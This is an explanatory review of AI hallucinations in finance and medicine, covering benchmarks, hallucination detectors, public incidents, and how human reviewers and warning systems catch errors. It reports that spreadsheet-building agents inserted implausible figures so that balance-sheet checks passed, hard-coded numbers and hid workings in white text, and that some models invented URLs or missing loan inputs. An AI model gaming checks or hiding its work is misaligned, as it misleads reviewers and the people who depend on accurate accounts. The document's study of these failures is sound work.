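
In one example from the paper, two models reached a wrong figure through reasoning that looked sensible. A property fund had bought 90% of a venture that owned a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons. The models were given a sentence that stated the centre's price, $62.1 million, and had to fill in the missing amount that the fund paid for its interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the centre's price and answered $55.9 million.

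But the venture had borrowed much of the purchase price. A table in the report listed an 18.1% share of the centre and put that share of the mortgage at $7.2 million, which implies a total mortgage of about $39.7 million. Subtracting the mortgage from the price leaves $22.4 million, and 90% of that is the $20.2 million the company had reported. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. The $55.9 million figure leaves out the mortgage, but its arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would not catch the error.

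### Which errors an automatic detector misses

A firm can have a second language model check the first one's answers and flag any that the source doesn't support before the user sees them. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested which errors such a detector misses. They had a model write false answers to questions about filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The answers fell into nine categories, including wrong numbers, wrong periods, wrong companies and invented regulatory requirements.

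The detector classified 80.2% of 4,086 answers correctly, but its miss rate ranged from 5.3% in the best category to 46.8% in the worst. A firm that knew only the overall accuracy might not realise that the detector would miss nearly half of the errors of one type.

The detector's miss rate did not vary with document length. Surprisingly, it missed large rewrites of the correct answer more often than small edits. An analyst who assumes that only subtle errors get past the detector could therefore overlook large ones.

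Chen and colleagues then divided the detector's task into two steps, first deciding whether an answer was false and then naming the type of error. Accuracy rose to 95.6%, but under the new instructions the detector compared each answer with the correct one as well as with the filing. A bank checking a new answer doesn't have the correct one to compare it with, so it shouldn't expect the same result.

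In the original answer pairs from the underlying collection of questions, the false answers were also longer, averaging 76.5 words against 35.0 for the true ones, so a detector could do fairly well by flagging long answers without reading the filing. Because a model wrote the errors on request, none of these figures measures how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use.

### Research and spreadsheets that take many steps

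Recent models have largely mastered the older tests, which mostly ask for one figure from one document. Two harder tests, both named *FrontierFinance*, appeared in 2026.

The first comes from Samaya AI, which builds research software for investors. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) collected 220 requests of the kind an investment analyst receives, and finance experts wrote an average of 52.5 pass-or-fail criteria for each. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the criteria and GPT-5.6 Sol met 46.8%. Samaya's own system scored highest, at 56.0%, but this result needs independent confirmation.

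The failure rate of about 50% includes both missing facts and wrong ones, and the paper doesn't separate the two, so it can't be read as a hallucination rate. The results do show that long reports are often incomplete. Claude Fable 5 met only 57.6% of the criteria that the experts considered essential. Samaya's system met 80% of the essential criteria on the easiest third of the requests and 37% on the hardest third.

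Claude Opus 4.8 did better with access to financial data, meeting 33.0% of the criteria with web search alone and 45.0% with tools that included company filings, market prices and a calculator.

The researchers also found that Claude Fable 5 sometimes invented web addresses, which software can easily notice because a missing page returns an error message, unlike a false profit figure. About 27% of the web pages the model tried to open were on sites that had not come up in its searches, so it had produced the addresses from its training. These addresses failed more often than the ones it had found by searching, partly because some didn't exist and partly because some sites block automated visitors.

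The other *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can build the spreadsheets that banks use to value companies and plan takeovers. Finance professionals graded ten of these tasks without relying on an automatic judge.

| | Average score | Average time | Spreadsheets that needed rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
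| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | about 1 hour | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | about 40 minutes | 6 of 10 |

The study gives no hallucination rate, but it describes fabricated values in otherwise valid spreadsheets. Many of these values were in balance sheets. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its shareholders' equity, so a balance sheet that shows $500 million in assets but $488 million in liabilities and equity contains a mistake. An analyst should look for the missing $12 million. The agents often inserted an implausible figure to make the two sides match, so the check passed with the original mistake still in place.

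Other shortcuts made the work hard to review. Both agents often typed in fixed numbers instead of formulas, so nobody could trace the results. One agent replaced a standard spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows of unlabelled workings in white text.

### Credit files

Academic tests probably cover lending so little because loan files, unlike company filings, are not public. Loan files are also often incomplete. An applicant may leave out a tax return or not mention a second loan, and the software then has to report the gap instead of filling it.

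JurisTech (2026), a vendor of lending software, tested how eight models handle such gaps. In one sample question, the models had to calculate the return on equity of a food stall that makes $3,200 a month. The owner and his three brothers had put in $15,000, but the question didn't give the size of his share, and all the multiple-choice answers were wrong. Some models pointed out the missing information. Others made up interest rates, incomes or investments and calculated from them.

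Adding an instruction to answer "truthfully and honestly" improved three of the models but made two others slightly worse. JurisTech used only 15 finance questions, had the models grade one another, and published ratings such as "good" and "bad" instead of error rates. The test therefore shows that models can invent missing inputs, but not how often they would do so with a real loan file.

An invented income or debt can reverse the decision for an applicant near the lender's cutoff, as in the debt-to-income example. A false explanation can also do harm. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of her short employment history, but the model falsely writes that she missed two payments. She may spend months disputing that claim.

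### Advice to customers

Bank employees usually don't check a chatbot's answer before the customer reads it, so the only reviewer is the customer, who asked because she didn't know the answer.

Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, cites TD Bank as reporting that the share of Americans using AI to help manage their money rose from 10% to 55% in a year. Lo, a finance professor at MIT, considers current models fairly reliable on general questions, such as why to spread investments, but he is concerned that they deliver good and bad advice in the same confident tone. He advises people to use the models to explore options and prepare for a conversation with a human adviser, and to be very careful with calculations about their own finances. In his expert opinion, letting an AI agent invest independently would "be a bad mistake at this time."

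The best-known cases of chatbots inventing company policy come from outside finance. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes two. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, although the airline had no such policy. A support bot at Cursor, which makes coding software, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device, and the false rule spread through online forums before the company corrected it. A bank's chatbot could similarly invent a fee waiver or a withdrawal right, and a customer might act on it the same day. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, listed hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 report.

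### Invented sources in professional reports

Most of the public incidents involve documents from professional firms. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how businesses use AI. The report made false claims about several organisations, according to *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a *Financial Times* article on Swissinfo. One claim was that the Swiss bank UBS had built AI agents into its investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring. UBS called the claims "factually incorrect".

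GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, identified the errors as hallucinations, and the *Financial Times* verified the inaccuracies. KPMG removed the report from some of its websites and began an investigation. By then, several industry publications and a Czech newspaper had spread the false claims by citing the report's findings.

The other large firms have had similar trouble:

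- EY Canada withdrew a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes. As Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* explains, several of the sources it cited did not exist.
- Deloitte's Australian branch had to refund part of a A$440,000 fee for a government report, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Další „bod“ pro halucinující umělou inteligenci*. The report contained invented quotations from a court judgment and references to academic papers that did not exist.
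- The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador asked Deloitte to check every citation in a health plan after four turned out to be wrong or to refer to sources that did not exist.

According to 9fin, a news service covering debt markets, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 that an emergency motion it had filed contained fabricated citations and misquoted rulings. The firm had to correct six filings.

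These documents show that hallucinations got through the procedures of firms that advise others on accuracy, though none of the documents was a loan approval or a trade. KPMG had already told staff in its guidelines to check content and verify sources. Gaetano (2026) reports in *False info, real problems* that even the world's largest accounting firms have not brought the problem under control.

A survey suggests that many more errors reach clients without becoming public. It was announced in *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), a press release from Macabacus, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for checking financial documents. Randall's *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (2026) covers the same survey, but its headline goes further than the data, because the respondents were individuals, not firms, and reported what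 they believed had happened. Ten colleagues who remembered the same error would count ten times. The question also covered any error made by AI, not just hallucinations.

### A payment that nobody could reverse

The clearest public case of an AI agent sending money by mistake is that of Lobstar Wilde, an experimental cryptocurrency agent with its own digital wallet and an account on the social network X. In February 2026, a user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $350 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent him 53 million of its own tokens.

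Reports of the amount differ because the tokens' price was changing. According to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350*, they were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $442,000 at their peak. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes and received only about $40,000 because there were few buyers.

Nobody has established that a hallucination caused the transfer. One observer suggested that the agent misread its balance data, treating millions of tokens as thousands, which would resemble the scale errors in the company accounts. The agent's own posts described an attempt to send four dollars, but they are weak evidence because they are also model output and don't match the request for 4 SOL.

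The size of the loss is easier to explain. According to Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026), the agent had no transfer limit and no approval step, both standard at banks, and nobody could cancel the transaction afterwards. A $500 limit would have stopped the payment whatever the cause of the error.

ITC.ua also links to a report that faulty code written by Claude Opus 4.6 cost Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, almost $1.8 million. A programming mistake isn't necessarily a hallucination, though. Public examples of a hallucinated output directly causing a loan, trade or payment at a conventional bank are hard to find. That may be because such errors are rare, or because banks catch them or don't publish them.

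### What differs from medicine

Financial figures are often easier to check than clinical findings. A program can recalculate a debt ratio from the payslips, but it can't verify by calculation whether a patient mentioned chest pain. In Singh and Pawar's chain of financial agents, automatic checks after every step kept most of the planted errors out of the final report.

Recalculation works only if the checker has the right source and uses the right method. Anyone who repeated the 90% calculation for Mohawk Commons would get $55.9 million again. A balance sheet with an invented entry still adds up. A program that confirms that a company's costs rose by 8.3% can't determine whether supply-chain problems caused the increase.

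Financial decisions can also be faster and far more numerous than medical ones. A doctor reviews one patient's note at a time, while a lender's software can process thousands of applications overnight. If the software misreads a new payslip format, by morning it will have recorded the wrong income for every applicant who used that format. But the volume can help the lender find the fault, because an error that would go unnoticed in one file can show up as a sudden jump in average income across thousands.

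Money is often easier to restore than health, since a bank can refund a fee, correct a valuation or pay compensation. But some payments, like the cryptocurrency transfer, are final within seconds.

### When many firms make the same mistake

If many firms use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 lenders each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax form. On average, one lender will misread it, and an applicant whom that lender wrongly refuses can try the other 99. If all 100 lenders use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none of them misreads the form and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is still one lender, but if the shared model misreads the form, an applicant who is wrongly refused has no other lender to try.

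An investment fund that overvalues a company because of a scale error loses money to better-informed buyers. If most funds make the same error, there may be too few of those buyers to correct the price.

Financial authorities have warned about this kind of dependence. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in major economies, listed reliance on a small number of AI suppliers and more closely correlated markets among the ways AI could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Both warnings describe possible future problems with AI models in general rather than hallucinations in particular.

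Using models from different companies reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, made by competitors, both gave the same wrong figure for the Mohawk Commons purchase, $55.9 million. A firm that accepted any answer two models agreed on would have accepted this error. This is only one example, and the study doesn't report how often different models made identical mistakes. That rate would be more useful to a regulator than another ranking of the models' accuracy.

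Firms that use different models can also repeat the same hallucination if they rely on the same source. Anyone who relied on the KPMG report for evidence that banks were adopting AI agents would have repeated its errors.

### Do reviewers in finance catch the errors?

The study by Krumdick and colleagues comes closest to a test of financial professionals checking AI work. The graders found fabricated values, but they had a detailed scoring guide and averaged more than two and a half hours per task. An analyst who expects the AI to save time may not spend that long. Krumdick and colleagues also didn't plant a known number of errors, so their results can't show what share the graders missed.

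When a language model graded the same kind of work, it consistently gave the AI spreadsheets higher scores than the experts did. Without the scoring guide, its scores correlated only weakly with theirs (0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation). With the guide, the correlation rose to 0.62.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on a different kind of error, discrimination. About 1,400 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the other one.

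This result is discouraging for human supervision, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch hallucinations. A discriminatory recommendation may contain no false statement, and a reviewer might have to compare many applicants to see the pattern, whereas she can find a false income by checking one applicant's payslip. The experiment does suggest that having a professional make the final decision is not enough to stop a faulty recommendation.

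Research on loan officers who override credit scores tests how well they judge whether a borrower will repay. An officer who overrides a score disagrees with its prediction, and the lender finds out whether she was right only if it makes the loan and waits. Officers may be good at this because they know things about a borrower that the score leaves out, but that doesn't show whether they would notice an invented figure in a well-written summary.

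*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports concern among bank leaders that bored employees will overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right. The clinical experiments give them reason to worry, but loan officers have an advantage over many of the clinicians in those studies because they can check a summary against the payslips, which are usually in the same file. A lender could measure how often its officers catch errors by altering the income in a few test summaries each month and counting how many they correct.

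## What makes human review catch more errors?

Reviewers catch more hallucinations if they know which outputs to doubt and have the time and skill to check them. The clearest improvement so far came from attaching warnings to individual cases, which was tested in a randomised trial. Explanations have helped some reviewers and misled others. Nearly all of this research is from medicine, so it applies to loan officers only by analogy.

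### When review is worth its cost

Review pays for itself when

major hallucination rate × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose 1% of a lender's AI summaries contain a major hallucination, and each one costs $10,000 if nobody corrects it, for an average loss of $100 per file. If an officer's review costs $20 per file, she must catch 20% of the hallucinations to break even. If she catches half, review saves $50 per file, or $30 after paying for her time. If she catches only 15.8%, like the junior clinicians who checked GPT-4o's output, review saves $15.80 per file, which is less than it costs.

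A better model makes this test harder to pass. If the rate of major hallucinations fell to 0.25%, the officer would have to catch 80% of them to cover the same $20.

The calculation leaves out several effects. Reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the officer did so in one file in 1,000, and each mistake cost the same $10,000, that would add $10 per file. But staff and suppliers may take more care if they expect someone to check their work, and a named reviewer can explain a refusal to the applicant and answer for it. The people who pay for review may also not be the ones harmed by errors. A hospital pays for its doctors' time but the patient suffers the wrong dose, so a hospital that counts only its own losses will review too little.

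Deterrence and accountability can justify a review that loses money on the formula, but only if the reviewer really checks.

### Warnings on individual cases

A warning on an individual file tells the officer where to spend her time.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different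 families.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on those cases, but the average doesn't show whether it did. The warnings could also have made some physicians less willing to follow correct advice. The trial also can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the case ratings, because the same group received both.

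Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a warning was likely to be right. In ordinary work, most warnings could be false alarms. Suppose a warning system flags 80% of major hallucinations and 10% of sound summaries. If ten of 1,000 loan files contain a major hallucination, it would flag eight of those ten and 99 of the 990 sound files, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. An officer who finds nothing wrong in 12 flagged files in a row may well stop taking the warnings seriously.

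A warning system this imprecise can still be worth having if the lender uses it to decide which files to review. The table applies the costs from the earlier example to the same 1,000 files.

| Files reviewed | Cost of review | Saved at a 50% catch rate | Saved at 15.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $15,800 |
| Only the 107 flagged | $2,140 | $40,000 | $12,640 |

With a weak reviewer, checking only the flagged files turns a loss of $4,200 into a gain of $10,500. With a better reviewer, it raises the gain from $30,000 to $37,860. However, two of the ten hallucinations are in unflagged files, which nobody opens. That may be acceptable for small loans but not for drug doses, where a single missed error can cost far more than $10,000.

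Telling reviewers how often a system is wrong may also keep them from overreacting to its mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of studies of clinicians working with AI, describes cases where people's trust dropped sharply after they saw the system make mistakes, even though it was performing within expected bounds. A clinician who has been told to expect one error in 50 has less reason to abandon a useful tool after seeing one error.

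### Explanations and experience

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check besides the conclusion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a diagnostic trial in which one physician noticed that the AI had based part of its reasoning on a fever, although the patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The physician objected, and the model corrected itself. The physician would not have seen the false premise if the model had given only a diagnosis.

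But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, which cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Others saw the same predictions with explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better than without explanations. The highlights gave clinicians no statement that they could check and find false.

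Written explanations are easier to check, but they also persuade people who lack the knowledge to check them more strongly. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions using an AI system with different kinds of explanation. Columbia DBMI reports that explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, the largest changes in both directions.

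On those figures, explanations raise lay users' average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). A developer could therefore report that explanations improve accuracy even though they make users worse at catching errors.

The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which fits Teng and colleagues' results. Xu suggests that experts judge the explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence. Xu also warned, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

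Experienced reviewers also miss AI errors, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

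If those shares carried over to the loan example as catch rates, the inexperienced reviewer would save $19.80 per file, slightly less than the cost of her time, and the very experienced reviewer would save $45.50. The lender could pay the very experienced reviewer twice as much and still save money. The comparison is rough because a mammogram category is a single judgement by a simulated system, and checking a loan file takes a different skill. Very experienced reviewers are also scarce, and in many hospitals residents check the AI drafts.

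### Who answers first

A reviewer who forms her own view before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may start from it and adjust too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Everett and colleagues tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. In one group, the AI analysed each case first. In the other, physicians answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then entered their answers and received the AI's view. In both groups, the system could then list where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

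| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI gives a second opinion | 82% |
| AI gives the first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which affect the patient most directly, and that difference was significant.

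This seems to contradict Xu's finding that both lay people and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. Both results are plausible if the AI is usually right, because a physician who scores 75% alone will score higher on average by deferring to a model that scores 87%. But Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's answers, so their scores don't show how much deference lowers accuracy when the model is wrong. A hospital that wants the best average result might show the AI's answer first, but one that relies on physicians to catch hallucinations has a stronger reason to have them answer before they see the AI's answer.

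Some physicians did worse after the second opinion even though they had answered first. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12 (8%). The dermatologists in the citation study had also answered first, and they still abandoned some correct answers. As in that study, thinking about the case again could explain part of the improvement, because the 75% baseline came from the same physicians' first answers.

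Anchoring also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when the physician's answers were already in the input, even though the prompt told the AI to disregard those answers. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, and a physician may take the agreement as confirmation.

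Software can prevent this by withholding the physician's answer from the model until the model has produced its own. A lender could use the same arrangement. The loan officer enters the applicant's income from the payslips, the model extracts it separately, and the software shows both figures only if they differ. This takes more of the officer's time, so the lender might require it only for large loans or for applicants near the cutoff.

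### AI as a check on the clinician

The clinician and the AI can also swap roles, with the clinician deciding and the AI looking for mistakes. A hallucination then usually appears as a false alert, which does harm only if the clinician acts on it. If the AI misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the AI, as long as the clinician hasn't become less careful.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has tested this arrangement more thoroughly than anyone else. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and are not physicians, provide most of its care. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, was the one that misread "FGC", and it gave advice only when a clinician asked. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 of its cases and found harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians kept 67 of those recommendations,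 more than half, in the final record. In 118 cases, the tool's advice led the clinician to remove a risk from her original notes, so the tool prevented more risks than it introduced.

The second version runs in the background and checks the notes as the clinician works. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice she can choose to read, and a red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the designers tried running the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. They now run it whenever she finishes a section of the record.

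Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped conduct it. The raters saw only the written record, so some of the improvement could reflect better notes rather than better care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

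The software alone didn't produce this improvement. In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues and showed each clinician how her record compared with others'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were only 4.3% lower in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards.

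A later, larger trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, though it doesn't rule out a modest one.

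In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinicians with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. In one case, AI Consult flagged a child's condition that a specialist later confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," said a clinician quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Such cases may be too rare to change average patient outcomes over two weeks, particularly when about 98% of patients do well anyway.

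Clinicians also fully followed the advice in only 195 of 1,000 red alerts. They followed it partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Experts judged 918 of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody introduced extra incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason for the weaker result.

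Running the model as a check cost about four cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. At that price, preventing one $10,000 error in 250,000 visits would cover the cost of running the model, but not of building it or coaching the staff.

### Filters before review

Automatic filters can block some hallucinations before a reviewer sees them, or flag them for review. Each kind of filter misses a different kind of error.

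The simplest filter is abstention. Kalai and colleagues showed in an experiment how a system can answer twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagree. A lender could send the files left unanswered to an officer. This works for guesses, which tend to vary, but it misses mistakes the model makes every time. It also rejects some correct answers. If the system abstains too often, officers still have to read most of the files.

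Semantic entropy is a more refined version of the same idea. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The system asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" count as one answer. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

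H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose a clinic's system asks ten times for a patient's current dose. If all ten answers are 5 mg, H is zero. If nine are 5 mg and one is 10 mg, H is 0.33. If the answers are split equally among five doses, H is 1.61, and the system should pass the question to a person.

Later methods reduce the computation or refine the grouping. Semantic entropy probes, also from 2024, estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer, so the system doesn't have to generate ten. Kernel language entropy measures how similar answers are in meaning instead of classifying them only as "same meaning" or "different meaning".

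All of these methods measure whether the model is consistent, so they miss errors it makes consistently. If the chart contains an outdated dose of 5 mg, the model may repeat it ten times out of ten, and H will be zero. This gap is serious because in the tests with planted details, the model's most likely response was often to accept the false detail.

Recalculating figures from the source documents can catch errors even when the model repeats them consistently. If three monthly payslips each show $5,200, a program can multiply by 12, get $62,400 and flag a summary that gives the applicant's annual income as $84,000. In Singh and Pawar's financial chain, this kind of check caught three-quarters of the planted errors when it ran right after the figures were extracted. Such a check fails if the program misreads a document or uses the wrong method, as with Mohawk Commons. It also can't verify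 statements that aren't figures.

A second language model can check any kind of statement, but it may share the first model's weaknesses. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a major hallucination and the checker misses 20% of these, whatever their cause. Then 0.4% of summaries still contain one after the check. Now suppose half of the hallucinations come from badly scanned documents that both models misread, and the checker misses all of those and 20% of the rest. It then misses 60% overall, and 1.2% of summaries still contain a major hallucination, three times as many.

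A lender can't use the checker's average accuracy on a standard test to tell these situations apart, because the average can hide a weak spot like the one in Chen and colleagues' detector. The lender has to test the checker on errors made by the lender's own model. Qazi and colleagues used three models from different families for their traffic light, which should reduce shared mistakes. But the researchers inserted the errors in that trial, and other models may find inserted errors easier to spot than the errors models tend to make themselves.

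A filter can also change how carefully people review what it lets through. In Korom and colleagues' study, the alert colours were a useful guide to where errors in diagnosis and treatment were more common, but a clinician who treated green as "correct" would have accepted many mistakes. Physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54.0% of those that ended with yellow and 33.6% of those that ended with green. For diagnoses, the rates were 46.2%, 35.3% and 20.5%. Error rates in the choice of diagnostic tests did not differ significantly between colours.

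### Workload, time pressure and loss of skill

Alerts add to the reviewer's work, and each additional one may get less attention. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 American primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017). Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. Those reminders came from fixed rules, not a language model, but Penda's designers had the same problem. Their early version raised so many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories that they had to set a more lenient threshold.

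*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output, increases when the output is harder to verify independently. A link to the exact line of the payslip may therefore help reviewers catch more errors than another instruction to be careful, though nobody appears to have tested this with loan officers.

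Time pressure seems to make automation bias more severe, but not necessarily more frequent. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate in 7% of cases. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, but the experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice and their estimates got worse. With only 28 participants, the study could have missed a moderate increase in frequency.

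Long use of AI could also erode the skills that reviewers need to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a video of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Agweyu and colleagues cite this study in raising the same concern.

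The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. The AI only read images, and finding a growth on a video is different from finding a false sentence in a note. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

In Korom and colleagues' Kenyan study, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. Among those who could see them, the share of visits in which the first check raised a red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. Some clinicians, however, may have learned only to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Nobody removed the tool afterwards to see whether clinicians still made fewer mistakes, whereas researchers in effect did this in the colonoscopy study.

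The difference may come from whether the clinician makes a judgement before the AI gives its own. AI Consult criticises a decision that the clinician has already made, so she keeps practising making decisions. The colonoscopy system points out growths while the doctor is still looking for them. If so, having the person answer first would help preserve her skill as well as her independence. Testing this would require a trial that followed the same clinicians for years and regularly measured their performance without AI.

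## Which decisions need a person's approval?

A decision may need a person's approval even if the AI almost never hallucinates. Someone has to answer for the result, the person affected needs a way to contest it, and some decisions depend on values that nobody gave the system.

### Reasons that don't depend on the catch rate

Even if a lender's AI system never hallucinated an applicant's income, the lender would still need people. If it refuses an applicant, someone has to explain why, take responsibility if the refusal was unjustified, and be able to change the result if her circumstances have changed. The lender's rules may also not fit her case. If her income fell for six months because she was caring for her dying father, someone has to decide how much that should count, because checking her payslips can't settle that question.

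John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, similarly told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability".

An officer who catches only 16% of hallucinations can still explain a refusal. On appeal, the applicant can point out the error, so the officer doesn't have to find it alone. But she needs time to read the file and authority to change the result. An appeal also helps only people who know something went wrong, and the patient with the false penicillin allergy may never read her record.

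A person has to approve a decision in advance when a mistake would do its damage before anyone could correct it, or when the right choice depends on what a particular person values. For example, whether an 88-year-old should have heart surgery depends partly on what she wants from her remaining years, but her values usually don't affect whether she should keep taking the same blood pressure tablets. Other kinds of supervision can happen afterwards, since a company can answer for a decision once it has been made, and an appeal always comes later.

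### When supervision protects the system instead of the patient

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rule. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. An agency that wants to use a doubtful system should have to show that the system is good enough. But a rule that a person must make the final decision makes every error look correctable, so the agency can skip that step and put a faulty system into use.

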